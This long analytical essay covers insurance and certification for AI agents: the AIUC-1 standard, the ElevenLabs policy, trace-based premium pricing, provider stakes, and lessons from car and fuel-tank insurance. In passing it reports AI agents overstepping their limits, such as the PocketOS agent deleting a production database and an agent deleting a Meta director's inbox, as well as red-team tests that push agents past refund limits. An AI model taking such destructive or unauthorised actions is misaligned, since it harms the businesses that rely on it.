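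The two requirements in the society group, on cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, have the least independent evidence, because the main evidence for both is the model developer's own test results. Trout thinks insurance has the most potential to reduce harm in rare disasters of this kind, but for these two risks the scheme adds little to what the developer has already done.

### One requirement, from wording to evidence

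AIUC-1 requires safeguards that stop an agent from using its tools to take unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or make decisions outside its intended scope (requirement D003, "Restrict unsafe tool calls"). A tool call is a command through which an agent uses another program, for example to issue a refund.

The standard then lists controls that would achieve this. The company should allow only approved functions and check the details of each call before the system carries it out. It should also cap the number and value of transactions and keep a log of every call. Human approval for sensitive operations is a supplementary control, which a company may leave out.

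AIUC's filing gives the example of an agent that might make an unauthorised refund. As evidence, the company shows the auditor the transaction limits, the log and the settings that restrict the agent's tools. Under a companion requirement, D004, an outside tester tries at least every three months to make the agent break these restrictions. If, say, the limit is $100 and the tester persuades the agent to refund $500, the company has to fix the fault and record both the result and the fix. AIUC's example also includes a retest.

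D003 does not specify how high the limit may be. Even a $1 million cap would count as a limit, so the strictness of the requirement depends on the auditor and on what the insurer will accept.

If PocketOS had enforced D003 before its accident, its agent could not have sent a deletion command that was not on the approved list. Another requirement suggests limiting each credential to a particular tool and session, which might have kept the powerful token out of the agent's reach. But AIUC-1 leaves human approval of deletions optional and does not require backups. It therefore lacks a check on whether an agent's changes can be undone, which AIUC's own researchers recommend to underwriters.

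It also matters which company holds the certificate. If Cursor had been certified, the auditor would have examined Cursor's product and had no reason to look at a token in one of PocketOS's files. AIUC accepts this limit and advises banks in its filing that a supplier's certificate doesn't prove the bank has set up its own agent properly.

### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs sells voice agents that answer customers' calls, make sales and schedule appointments. On 11 February 2026, ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it was the first company with a live insurance policy based on AIUC-1. Its agents had gone through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories.

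ElevenLabs' example of an insurable event is an agent giving a customer incorrect information, as happened at Air Canada. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, describes the policy as covering financial loss from hallucinations, plus data leaks. This sounds mainly like third-party liability, though a data leak also costs the company that suffers it.

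The announcement lists no exclusions, limit, deductible or price, and identifies the insurers only as "leading insurers". A business that uses an ElevenLabs agent therefore cannot tell from the announcement who would pay a large claim, or at what point the loss would fall back on ElevenLabs or on the business itself. TBPN Digest adds that these are traditional insurers working with AIUC. Stan reports that the insurance for a later customer, the coding service Lovable, comes through the Lloyd's of London market.

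It is also unclear how far the certificate extends. Businesses have deployed more than three million voice agents through ElevenLabs, each with its own instructions and access to data. ElevenLabs says that agents built on its platform are "up to 75% of the way" to certification, and that one customer, which uses a voice agent for property enquiries, completed the rest in four weeks. The remaining part matters because the customer decides what the agent knows and may do.

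ElevenLabs says the tests confirmed that its agents are robust, but it doesn't say how many tests they failed. Even a perfect score wouldn't rule out accidents. The tests average about 417 per category, and an agent that passes 417 independent tests could still have a true failure rate of up to 0.7% (the usual 95% upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests). The rate in practice may be much lower, because ordinary callers are easier to handle than testers trying to cause trouble, but testers can only try the failures they have thought of. An insurer also needs to know what each failure would cost, which a pass rate doesn't measure.

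### What rival policies pay for

AI insurance can pay out because a system performed badly or because someone made a legal claim. Armilla, a Canadian company, has designed one product of each kind with help from Lloyd's, which calls them a product warranty and a liability policy. The warranty covers the quality of an AI product, so its buyer can be paid without being sued. The liability policy pays legal fees and compensation when a company is sued over its AI. Armilla (2025) launched it with Chaucer and other Lloyd's underwriters, who bear the risk.

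The two triggers can overlap. According to The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies*, Armilla said its liability policy would have covered the Air Canada case if the chatbot had performed well below expectations. Suppose the airline had expected 3% of answers to be wrong, and 3% were wrong. The passenger would still have won, but the policy might have paid nothing because the chatbot performed as expected. This design protects a company if its system deteriorates, but not against losses from the errors it expected when it chose the system. Armilla (2026) later raised the limit to $25 million per organisation and advertised "all risks" cover, which suggests a broader trigger.

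Testudo sells liability insurance, which pays for legal claims, to companies that use generative AI. The insurers Atrium and QBE provide the capital, with $9.25m available (FinTech Global, *Testudo expands AI liability capacity to $9.25m*). In Atrium's announcement, QBE's Peta Kilian said that Testudo's risk scores help customers detect and evaluate potential liabilities. This is a narrower aim than detecting harm, a limitation Trout warned of in liability insurers generally.

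AgentInsured (2026) places Testudo among insurers for medium-sized companies (revenues of $10 million to $500 million). It lists Armilla and Munich Re's aiSure as options for larger ones. Very small deployers such as PocketOS have fewer specialist products to choose from.

### Does an insurer judge safety better than an auditor?

Supporters of AIUC's approach believe that an insurer will examine an agent more honestly than an auditor would. Stan argues that insurers' pricing provides more concrete accountability than a voluntary code, because someone must be willing to lose money if the controls fail. Neely (2026) goes further in *AIUC $40m*, writing that "the premium becomes the audit". The argument has some merit, because an auditor that wrongly approves an agent keeps its fee and risks mainly its reputation, while an insurer that makes the same mistake pays the claims.

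The argument works best when the company that judges the agent also bears the losses. In AIUC's case, other insurers provide much or all of the capital, and ElevenLabs does not say whether AIUC shares in the losses. Suppose an intermediary earns a 15% commission on a $100,000 premium, and the agent's expected claims are $150,000 a year. The insurer keeps $85,000 and loses $65,000 on average, while the intermediary makes $15,000. The intermediary, like an auditor, would therefore gain from approving this agent. Insurers can correct this by linking the commission to profits or withdrawing the intermediary's authority to sell policies, but they may need several years of claims to notice the problem.

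Policy limits weaken the argument further. Neely repeats AIUC's premise that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. Armilla's maximum of $25 million would cover one-eighth of that. An insurer with this limit gains if such an accident becomes less likely, but not if a control reduces the damage from $200 million to $50 million, because it would pay $25 million in both cases.

Insurers also have little experience with AI agents. A car insurer has handled millions of crash claims and may well know more about dangerous driving than an inspector does. An insurer of AI agents has a stronger motive than the auditor to judge risk well, because its own money is at stake, but it has had few claims so far and has to rely on much the same tests and documents.

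### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, helps applicants meet it, tests their agents, issues the certificate and arranges the insurance. Each role gives it a reason to want applicants to pass. arc42's outside description, *AIUC-1*, cautions that the standard is the commercial initiative of a single small company.

The outside auditor is the main safeguard. Schellman says its findings are free of conflicts of interest because it only assesses and never advises. That separates it from the company that helped fix the agent. But Schellman needs AIUC's permission to do these audits, and AIUC runs the technical tests that form part of the evidence. A strict auditor could find missing documents or weak settings, but would have more trouble noticing that the tests were too easy.

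TBPN Digest reports that AIUC modelled its standard on SOC 2, a security audit that software buyers often ask for, and on Moody's credit ratings. The comparison with Moody's is awkward because Weil's objection about shopping for favourable ratings applies here too.

In its filing, AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance and warns that reliance on a few providers or testing methods can cause "correlated false confidence". For an insurer, this is accumulation risk. If AIUC's tests miss a weakness, many certified agents may share it, and their owners could all make claims at around the same time.

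Combining the roles also has advantages. A company that sees both the test results and the claims can learn which tests predict accidents and revise the standard accordingly. AIUC publishes the standard and a record of changes, so outsiders would see if it removed a requirement. Because the test results are private, however, outsiders would not see if it graded more leniently.

Competition may push AIUC toward easier certification. Lovable, which became the first certified coding platform in July 2026, wanted to satisfy large companies' procurement departments, according to Stan. A certificate brings in the same contracts whether the agent passed easily or barely, so a seller has reason to prefer the quickest one its customers will accept. If AIUC became much stricter, applicants could go to another certifier or buy a policy from Armilla. One ElevenLabs customer needed four weeks, perhaps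 because the platform had already done most of the work or because the examination was light. ElevenLabs says the process made that customer's agent safer, which would mean that certification changed the product, but ElevenLabs sells the platform.

For now, the prospect of sales is probably a stronger incentive to get certified than a lower premium. Companies that would never buy insurance voluntarily, including judgment-proof ones, will get certified if their customers insist on it. A small company whose customers don't ask for a certificate has little incentive to get one. A rule requiring transaction limits and restricted tools would apply to that company too, and those controls work equally well without an insurance policy.

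### How fast a test result ages

A crash test remains informative for years because the car stays the same, but an agent can change overnight if its developer switches to a new model or an employee gives it another tool or a broader permission.

AIUC-1 deals with this mainly through repeated testing. Gustafsson, writing for Lovable, says the company goes through new tests every quarter to keep its certificate. Between these tests, the standard requires a named person to approve important changes and the company to test them internally before putting them into use. An agent that changes the day after an outside test could therefore run for almost three months with only its owner's checks. AIUC's filing recommends that banks reassess an agent whenever its model, instructions, tools or permissions change. This is sensible, but it depends on somebody recognising the change, and nobody at PocketOS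 would have reported a token in the wrong file as a change to the agent.

Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, offers a different solution. Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) reported its launch in October. Disrupts' *Harbor raises $10M to insure and govern enterprise AI agents* (2026) describes a service that combines insurance with real-time measurement of the risk from a customer's agents. With these measurements, an insurer could notice the day an agent gained a new permission, and might eventually set prices from records of what agents do. However, the customer would have to let an outside company watch its systems continuously. The deletion at PocketOS took only nine seconds, and monitoring can prevent an accident like that only if something intervenes in time.

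### What claims data would have to show

AIUC's filing, ElevenLabs's announcement and Schellman's guide contain no claims data showing that certified agents cause less harm. They describe controls and tests, and AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it was not submitting a case study. The ElevenLabs policy was less than ten months old at the start of December 2026, so its claims record could provide little evidence either way.

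A convincing comparison would need many more customers. Suppose certification halves a company's yearly chance of a claim, from 2% to 1%. An insurer would need a year of records from about 2,300 certified companies and as many uncertified ones to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an effect on rare catastrophes would take far more companies.

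Even then, certified companies might have fewer accidents because careful companies are more likely to apply. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing companies that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed, since the two groups should be similar in other ways. AIUC could prepare for such a study now by keeping every applicant's scores and recording later accidents among those it turned down.

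## An experiment in pricing agents by what they do

AIUC judges an agent mainly by periodic tests, but an insurer could instead look at the work the agent does. An agent's trace, the log of its tool calls, can show every file it read, every command it ran and every payment it sent. Trace-economic underwriting, a method published in 2026, sets a price using that trace together with the policy's terms and the assets the customer has exposed to the agent. It prices one task for one customer at a time, whereas business insurers usually start from a customer's revenue and sector.

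The actuary Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, explains why insurers have found agents hard to price: "The audit trail is thin, and the behavior is nondeterministic." Nondeterministic behavior means that an agent may act differently when given the same task twice. In one of Li's examples, an agent deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's superintelligence lab, and it was difficult to reconstruct what the agent had done and why.

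### From an action to a premium

The method sorts each tool call into a class, such as reading, writing, payment or deletion. It uses fixed rules rather than a language model's judgement so that a customer or claims adjuster can check the result. It then scores the action on five features, each from 0 to 1.

| Feature | What it measures | Weight for coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | How hard the action is to undo | Multiplies all the others |
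| Blast radius | How many files, records or services the action affects | 0.35 |
| Uncertainty | How much the agent's choice would vary if it tried again | 0.25 |
| Timing | How little chance remains to catch an error | 0.15 |
| Attribution | How clearly the log would prove that the agent caused a loss | 0.25 |

The score is the weighted sum of the last four features, multiplied by irreversibility. A fully reversible action therefore scores zero, however much it affects. Irreversibility is 0 for reading a file, 0.10 for editing a file under version control, 0.70 for a recoverable deletion and 1.00 for a permanent deletion.

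The researchers give the example of a coding agent that repairs the way a program reads dates and then rewrites the records in a live database. These are the only two of its ten actions that change anything. The repair scores 0.08, and the database rewrite scores 0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90), or 0.62.

The score for the whole task, R, combines the average over all actions (60%) with the average over the riskiest ones (40%), so that a dangerous action still raises the score noticeably when most actions are safe. Here R is 0.29. A fixed curve, 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6R)), converts this into a 22% chance of harm.

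The expected claim depends on that chance, the possible loss and the policy. In its simplest form:

expected claim = chance of harm × (loss − deductible), with the amount in brackets capped at the policy limit

The method lowers this figure if the customer shares part of each loss above the deductible, or if the log would be weak evidence that the agent was the cause. The premium adds a 5% margin, a charge for extreme losses and $50 for administration:

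premium = 1.05 × expected claim + 0.3 × average claim in the worst 5% of cases + $50

The database task put $29,200 at stake. With no deductible, the expected claim is $6,453 and the premium is $12,324. Few companies would pay that much to insure ten steps of work. A sensible customer would first test the rewrite on a copy of the database, which the agent had not done.

### When a check is worth making

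The same estimates can show when somebody should check an action before the agent takes it. A check is worth making when it costs less than the claim it avoids.

Suppose a task carries a 1% chance of a deletion that would cost $500,000, and the policy has a $50,000 deductible. The insurer would pay $450,000 for the deletion, so the expected claim is $4,500. A $40 review that removes 90% of the risk would reduce expected claims by $4,050, so it is clearly worth doing. The review would still roughly break even if the chance of a deletion were only 1 in 10,000.

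The review has an even larger effect on the premium. Without the review, one in five of the worst 5% of cases involves the $450,000 claim, so the average claim in that group is $90,000 and the full premium is about $31,800. The review reduces the premium to about $3,200. Most of the premium is the charge for extreme losses, which pays for the capital an insurer must hold in case of a large claim. An insurer covering thousands of unrelated tasks could charge much less, because few of them would go wrong at once.

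This rule is based on claims rather than harm. A possible loss of $45,000 would fall entirely within the deductible, so the review would save the insurer nothing. The customer would still benefit, because the $40 review would avoid $405 in expected losses.

A worse side effect of the attribution feature is that poor logs lower an agent's score and premium without making the agent safer, because they make it harder to prove that the agent caused a loss. This is a version of Trout's concern that a liability insurer can reduce liability without reducing harm. An insurer using the method would have to make complete logs a condition of cover.

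### Accurate prices did not reduce losses

The researchers first tested the method on invented data. They generated five sets of 5,000 tasks for four kinds of customer. These ranged from one that let agents only read documents, with an average of $2,000 in exposed assets, to a financial company with $250,000. Because they had generated the data, they knew the true expected loss on every task. A flat price was off by $17,700 on average, and the trace-based price was off by $569.

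The flat price is easy to improve on because it charges a customer with document work as much as a financial company. Prices based on the type of customer and task also improved on it. But the test does illustrate adverse selection. Under the flat price, customers with low-risk document and web work overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and left, which raised the price for the rest.

The researchers then applied the method to 1,000 real records of coding agents at work, attaching hypothetical customers and losses to each. They compared several ways of deciding when to check an agent's actions.

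| Policy | Share of tasks checked | Average loss in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flat or trace-based price, no checks | None | About $11,000 |
| Check every deletion, database action and payment | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Check when the avoided claim exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |
| Check when a panel of AI models recommends it | 51.3% | About $3,100 |

The most important result, in the first row, is that losses were just as large under the trace-based price as under the flat one, even though the trace-based price was far more accurate. A premium determines who pays for a deleted database but doesn't prevent the deletion. Only the checks reduced losses, and the method's own rule reduced them by 72%.

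This doesn't refute the argument that risk-based premiums encourage care. In the earlier example, such a premium gave a company a $2 million incentive to isolate its agents. The experiment left out that response because the agents and their owners behaved the same way at any price. A price can reduce harm only if it reaches someone who can change what the agent does, and reaches them before the harmful action.

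The simplest policy in the table, checking every deletion, database action and payment, cut the worst losses by a little over half, about three-quarters of the reduction that the full method achieved. It requires no estimate of anyone's assets and no insurance policy, so a company could adopt it immediately and a regulator could require it. However, it interrupts 257 tasks in every thousand, compared with 188 under the full method.

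### Why a shared fault does not average out

Insurance usually becomes more predictable as the number of customers grows. Suppose 100,000 customers each have a separate 1% chance a year of losing $50,000. Claims average $500 per customer, and that average typically varies by only about $16 from year to year. An insurer that charges a little over $500 will almost always have enough to pay the claims.

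Now suppose the 1% chance belongs to a fault in a model that all the customers use. The long-run average is still $500, but in 99 years out of 100 nobody claims, and in the other year everybody does. The researchers show that, as the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches

q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

where q is the chance of the shared fault, μ₁ is the average claim when it occurs and μ₀ is the average claim when it does not. The differences between individual customers contribute a further term, but that term is divided by the number of customers and so disappears. The number of customers does not appear in the part that remains.

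If q is 1%, μ₁ is $50,000 and μ₀ is zero, the standard deviation is about $4,975 per customer, whether the insurer has 100,000 customers or 10 million.

The researchers use the same 1% and $50,000 to estimate how much a shared fault would add to an insurer's expected claims. It would add $50 million for 100,000 customers and $5 billion for 10 million. These averages include the many years with no fault. In a year when the fault occurs, it would add $5 billion and $500 billion in claims, respectively. An insurer with less than $50,000 available per customer would fail that year, so adding customers cannot bring its chance of failure below 1%.

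Policy limits, reinsurance and public backstops can cap or share this bill. The developer can also reduce the number of customers affected by a single fault. If the customers were divided equally among ten models with unrelated faults, the typical variation would fall from $4,975 to about $1,573. Some fault would occur almost ten times as often, but each would affect only a tenth of the customers. Releasing an update to a few customers first would help for a similar reason.

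### Invented losses and hand-written rules

The accuracy figures depend heavily on how the researchers built the data. For each invented task, they drew a true chance of failure and then generated the agent's actions from that chance, adding some random noise. The method's estimates therefore ranked tasks almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.948 between estimated and true risk.

Real records were much less informative. Given one failed coding task and one successful one, the method rated the failed task as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the sequence of tool calls did so 68% of the time. A failed coding task may harm nobody, so the method's result doesn't show that it can predict insurance claims.

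An expert audit gives some support to the labels. A second expert reviewed 300 of the real records and accepted 295 of the suggested labels unchanged, but saw the suggestions before deciding, which tends to increase agreement. The reviewers endorsed the reasoning behind the loss estimate at least partly in all of the records, but fully in only 53.7%.

The dollar amounts are not based on insurers' claims. The researchers checked their scale against 31 public incidents, with losses ranging from $812 for Air Canada to a projected $2.3 billion for a cyberattack on the American payments company Change Healthcare. Most of the incidents were ordinary software failures or data breaches. The 72% reduction is also partly an assumption. The coding tasks were already finished, so no actions were stopped, and the researchers had to assume how much of the loss a check would have prevented.

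Small choices in the rules can have large effects. The method defines the riskiest actions as the worst fifth, which in the database example means two actions, with scores of 0.62 and 0.08. The researchers' calculation uses only the worst one. Using both would lower the estimated chance of harm from 22% to 13%. The method raises an alert when that chance passes 15% and the current action is hard to undo, so with the correction, the database rewrite would not have triggered one. The rules also sometimes classified coding work as financial because it contained financial words.

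The method is meant only for agents with a defined role, meaning fixed kinds of task and limited permissions. An insurer learns prices from records of comparable past tasks. The number of records it needs is proportional to the number of features it has to consider and to the inverse square of the information that traces add, so if traces are half as informative, it needs four times as many records. A general-purpose agent can do so many things that few past tasks are comparable. The researchers exclude such agents, as well as catastrophic risks.

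In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) suggest examining a model's internal activity to measure how rigid its preferences are, how independently it works and how persistently it pursues goals, then charging more for higher levels of these traits in sensitive work. They have not tested the idea. The measurements could inform a price before the agent has any history of past tasks, but an insurer would still need to know what the agent could damage.

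### Making providers post a stake

Another approach is to make an agent's provider put up money in advance and lose it if the agent misbehaves. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, have built a working version:

1. The provider makes a promise that a program can check, for example that an email assistant will write only to addresses on a list. It deposits money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases funds according to fixed rules.
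2. While the agent works, software records each tool call and sends the user a signed fingerprint of the log. If anyone alters the log later, it will no longer match.
3. A user who finds a broken promise files a claim and posts a small bond, which the provider keeps if the claim fails.
4. The provider has three days to send the log to an independent verifier. If the log shows a violation, or doesn't arrive in time, the user receives a fixed payout from the deposit.

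Despite its name, the scheme is more like a performance bond than insurance, because the provider pays for its own failures and does not share the risk. Its requirements also differ from those of trace-based pricing.

| What it needs | Trace-based pricing with checks | Forfeited stake |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of risk | The chance and size of each loss | A payout large enough to influence the provider |
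| Rules | Scores for each kind of action | Promises that a program can check |
| Records | Available before a harmful action takes effect | Complete and protected from tampering |
| Money | Insurer's capital, enough for a shared fault | Provider's deposit, enough for simultaneous claims |
| People | Someone who can stop the action | A user who notices the violation and an independent verifier |

The system needs promises that can be checked, which is a serious restriction. Across three sets of tests, it detected a violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained one and raised false alarms in 6.7% of the runs that did not. When agents also recorded permissions and other key facts in a structured form, the detection rate rose to 79.8% and the false alarm rate to 7.4%.

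The system caught more than 90% of successful attacks in one test, where Hua and colleagues knew the attacks in advance and could write promises against specific actions, such as sending a particular phishing link. In customer-service work, it caught only 18% of the runs with violations when it used ordinary records and 60% when it used the better ones. Recording cost less than a cent per session, so price shouldn't stop providers from keeping good records.

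A stake deters an agent less when some violations go undetected. *Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2025) proposes that an insurer post most of the stake on an agent's behalf, with a deductible that the agent forfeits if it misbehaves. In the paper's model, the agent behaves honestly if its own stake plus the value of its future business exceeds what it would gain by misbehaving. If the gain is $10,000 and the future business is worth $4,000, any stake above $6,000 is enough. But the model assumes a verifier that never makes mistakes. If the verifier catches only 63.6% of misbehaviour and the agent loses nothing when it isn't caught, the stake has to be about $11,700.

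Accidents don't fit this model well. The PocketOS agent gained nothing by deleting the database, and a language model has no money of its own to lose. A stake can prevent such an accident only by giving the agent's owner a reason to restrict its tools. A fixed payout of $1,000 gives the owner little reason to prevent a $500,000 loss, and Hua and colleagues have no method for setting the amount. Estimating the expected claim from the agent's trace could help, if insurers had data on real losses to base the estimate on.

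The deposit can also run out. A dishonest provider could make its agent break a promise in a session of its own and pay itself the deposit before real users claim it. A shared fault could also empty the deposit, even if the provider is honest. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested a related scheme that first tries to repair the damage and then pays for what remains. A bond of ten times the maximum payout covered eight simultaneous failures but ran short at sixteen. The scheme excludes leaked data and irreversible transfers because neither repair nor a payment agreed in advance can adequately remedy them.

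A stake can absorb part of each loss before an insurance policy pays. The Agentic Risk Standard, described in *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026), combines provider collateral with an underwriter who covers losses on tasks that put a customer's funds at risk. The study of trace-economic underwriting simulated a premium of this kind, discounted for the collateral. It covered claims and administrative costs in at most 4.5% of the simulated periods. A premium with a heavy charge for extreme losses covered them in 79.8%, but fewer customers were willing to pay it.

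Evidence from the oil industry suggests that making companies back their liabilities in advance can change how they behave. A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas producers to buy insurance for damage beyond their own assets, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small producers' environmental results improved substantially and their output fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. A compulsory stake might similarly push some small agent providers out of the market. However, the Texas insurers considered each producer's safety record when setting premiums, whereas a fixed deposit ties up the same amount of money whether a provider is careful or careless.

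## Car insurance and fuel tank insurance: measured effects on accidents

Small Texas oil producers did less environmental damage once the state made them buy insurance, but American drivers may have taken less care when insurance became compulsory. Gas stations in Michigan had fewer fuel leaks after they moved from a state fund to private insurers. Changes in the law let researchers estimate how insurance affected accidents among drivers and at gas stations.

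### Compulsory car insurance and traffic deaths

The number of American states requiring drivers to carry insurance rose from 22 in 1975 to 45 by 1997. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003; journal version 2004) used the spread of these laws to test whether insurance makes people drive less carefully.

Cohen and Dehejia used only the changes in insurance that the laws produced, a method economists call instrumental variables. Simply comparing states with many and few uninsured drivers would be misleading, because dangerous roads may lead people to buy insurance. The method estimates the effect on people who bought insurance because they had to. The data cover all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. The analysis adjusts for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes from year to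 year, and factors such as income, unemployment and crime.

The laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. Traffic deaths rose by about 2% for each percentage point the share fell.

The likely mechanism is moral hazard, with the new buyers taking less care once they were insured. People who skip insurance often have little to lose in a lawsuit, but even a small stake can give them a reason to take some care. In the earlier example, the company with $50 million in assets would still have paid $300,000 a year to isolate its agents if it were uninsured, but it would pay nothing for isolation if it had insurance at a flat premium.

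The result is fragile, however. If each point adds 2% to deaths, the laws should have raised deaths by about 5%. But Cohen and Dehejia also estimated the laws' effect on deaths directly, and found a tiny fall that could easily be due to chance. That estimate covers more years than the main result, which relies on figures on uninsured drivers that start only in 1976. The main result also shrinks by almost 80% and loses statistical significance when the analysis is limited to a four-year window around each law. The smaller sample explains some of the lost significance, but not why the estimate is so much smaller.

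Cohen and Dehejia suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured became more careful because they were now breaking the law, and that this hid the harm done by newly insured drivers. If so, the laws affected deaths in two opposing ways, but the method assumes only one, so the true moral hazard would be larger than the estimate.

Other evidence is mixed. Cohen and Dehejia cite earlier work by Richard Derrig and colleagues that found no significant effect on death rates. However, increases between 1982 and 2006 in the minimum cover that states required were associated with higher death rates.

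Cohen and Dehejia also studied no-fault laws, which limit injured people's right to sue the other driver. These limits raised deaths by about 6% compared with compulsory insurance alone, although this estimate also becomes statistically insignificant in a four-year window. If the effect is real, the threat of a lawsuit made drivers more careful even though most of them had insurance.

### From a state fund to private insurers

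In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks. Most of these tanks are at gas stations, and cleaning up a large leak can cost more than a small station is worth. Owners could buy private insurance or join a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a fund that typically charged about $100 per tank a year and got most of its money from a fuel tax. Owners paid the same fee for a rusting 30-year-old tank as for a new one.

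By the mid-1990s, claims had bankrupted the funds in Michigan and Illinois. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and moved owners to private insurers from July 1995. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) used records of about 236,000 tanks to compare leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's switch. Careful owners could not cluster in one kind of insurance, because insurance was compulsory and almost everyone used the cheap state fund where there was one.

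| State | Insurance after mid-1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private, priced by risk | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that this prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

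Private premiums gave owners a financial reason to replace old tanks early. The insurer Zurich charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. An owner with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early. Yin and colleagues estimate that doing so would cost around $2,700, which is less than the savings under private insurance, while an owner covered by a state fund would have saved nothing.

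Owners seem to have responded in two ways. About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open, which cut their number of tanks by 16% while similar stations in Illinois barely changed theirs. The other half came from stations that closed. Michigan did not lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois, but the Michigan stations that closed had been more likely to leak.

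### How far to trust the fuel tank result

Private insurance might have reduced the reporting of leaks as well as leaks themselves, since Zurich raised premiums by 10% to 20% after a leak. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely. Owners who hid a leak risked fines of $11,000 a day and the loss of their insurance, and buyers of a site normally test the soil. These are good reasons to report, but Yin and colleagues did not measure unreported leaks.

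Michigan's rate before the switch may also have been unusually high because owners rushed to report leaks in 1992. According to the timeline in the state Underground Storage Tank System Cleanup Advisory Board's *The Report* (2013), the fund warned owners that year that it would stop accepting claims after 90 days, although it later continued to accept them. Owners who suspected a leak had good reason to look for it and report it before the deadline. Yin and colleagues left 1995 out of their averages but kept 1992. The timeline doesn't show whether owners did rush to report.

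Michigan changed other rules at about the same time. In 1995 and 1996 it replaced strict liability for leaks with liability based on who caused them, and it relaxed the requirement to clean every site to the same standard. The comparison cannot easily separate the effects of these changes from the effect of switching to private insurance. The study's margins of error account for mistakes in the records, but not for other events that affected Michigan alone.

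The size of the effect also depends on the comparison used. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.5 per 100 sites instead of 2.56. On that basis, the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks rather than 3,200. The result still supports risk-based pricing, and the early removal of old tanks is consistent with the incentive the premiums created. But only one state made the switch, so the exact figure deserves little confidence. Yin and colleagues called for replication in nine other states that had since closed their funds.

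Leaks fell by nearly half even in Illinois and Indiana, where premiums gave owners no reason to prevent them. Federal rules required leak detection by 1993 and protection against corrosion by 1998, and owners were closing old tanks in all three states. The study cannot isolate the rules' effect, but the fall shared by all three states was larger than the additional fall in Michigan. Enforcement was imperfect, and an EPA official told Yin and colleagues that state funds often paid owners who had broken the rules. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (2011) that insurance can work where firms ignore safety rules and where small firms escape fines by going bankrupt.

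### Fewer leaks, but less certain payment

Private insurers paid for cleanup less reliably. EPA (2011) examined 25 tank policies from 12 insurers after complaints about denied claims and gaps in coverage. Such policies often exclude leaks that began before a stated date, which is a problem when a tank has been corroding for years. EPA concluded that it may be unrealistic to expect insurance to cover every leak.

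Michigan's advisory board cited this study when it recommended a return to public funding. Six of the board's nine members came from fuel companies or trade associations, whose members would benefit from cheaper cover. In December 2014 the governor signed a law creating a new public fund, which partly reversed the policy that Yin and colleagues had found to reduce leaks (Michigan Department of Environment, Great Lakes, and Energy, *Michigan Underground Storage Tank Authority information and website launched!*, 2015).

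Risk-based pricing can also leave the riskiest owners without cover. According to EPA's *Insurance for USTs* (underground storage tanks), some owners of tanks at least 30 years old struggle to find or renew insurance, and small owners have the most trouble. Refusing cover encourages an owner to replace an old tank, but if the owner cannot afford to, the state may have to pay for a leak.

### Why the two results differ

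Cohen and Dehejia compared insured people with uninsured ones, while the fuel tank study by Yin and colleagues compared two kinds of insurance. The fuel tank study therefore doesn't show that private insurance made owners more careful than they would have been with no insurance. Trout calls such an increase in care a net regulatory effect, and neither study found one.

Car and tank insurers also had different information about their customers. A tank's age and material are easy to check and strongly related to leaks. Car insurers in this period could see a driver's age and past accidents, but not whether the driver was speeding. They therefore charged more for careless driving mostly after a crash or a traffic ticket, whereas tank insurers charged less for a better tank before anything had leaked.

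| Arrangement | What the insurer can see | Does care lower the price? | What the insured still bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car liability insurance, 1970–98 | Past accidents, but little of daily driving | Mostly through a clean record | Own injuries; usually no deductible on claims by others |
| State tank fund | Tank age and type | No | Lost business during cleanup |
| Private tank insurance | Tank age, type and past leaks | Yes, before any leak | A deductible of at least $5,000 or $10,000, and lost business |

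The insured's share of the loss probably explains less of the difference. Drivers risk their own lives in a crash, a far larger stake than a $5,000 deductible, yet the car study still found moral hazard. Station owners lost business during a cleanup under either kind of insurance, so that loss cannot explain why Michigan improved more than Illinois.

### What carries over to AI agents

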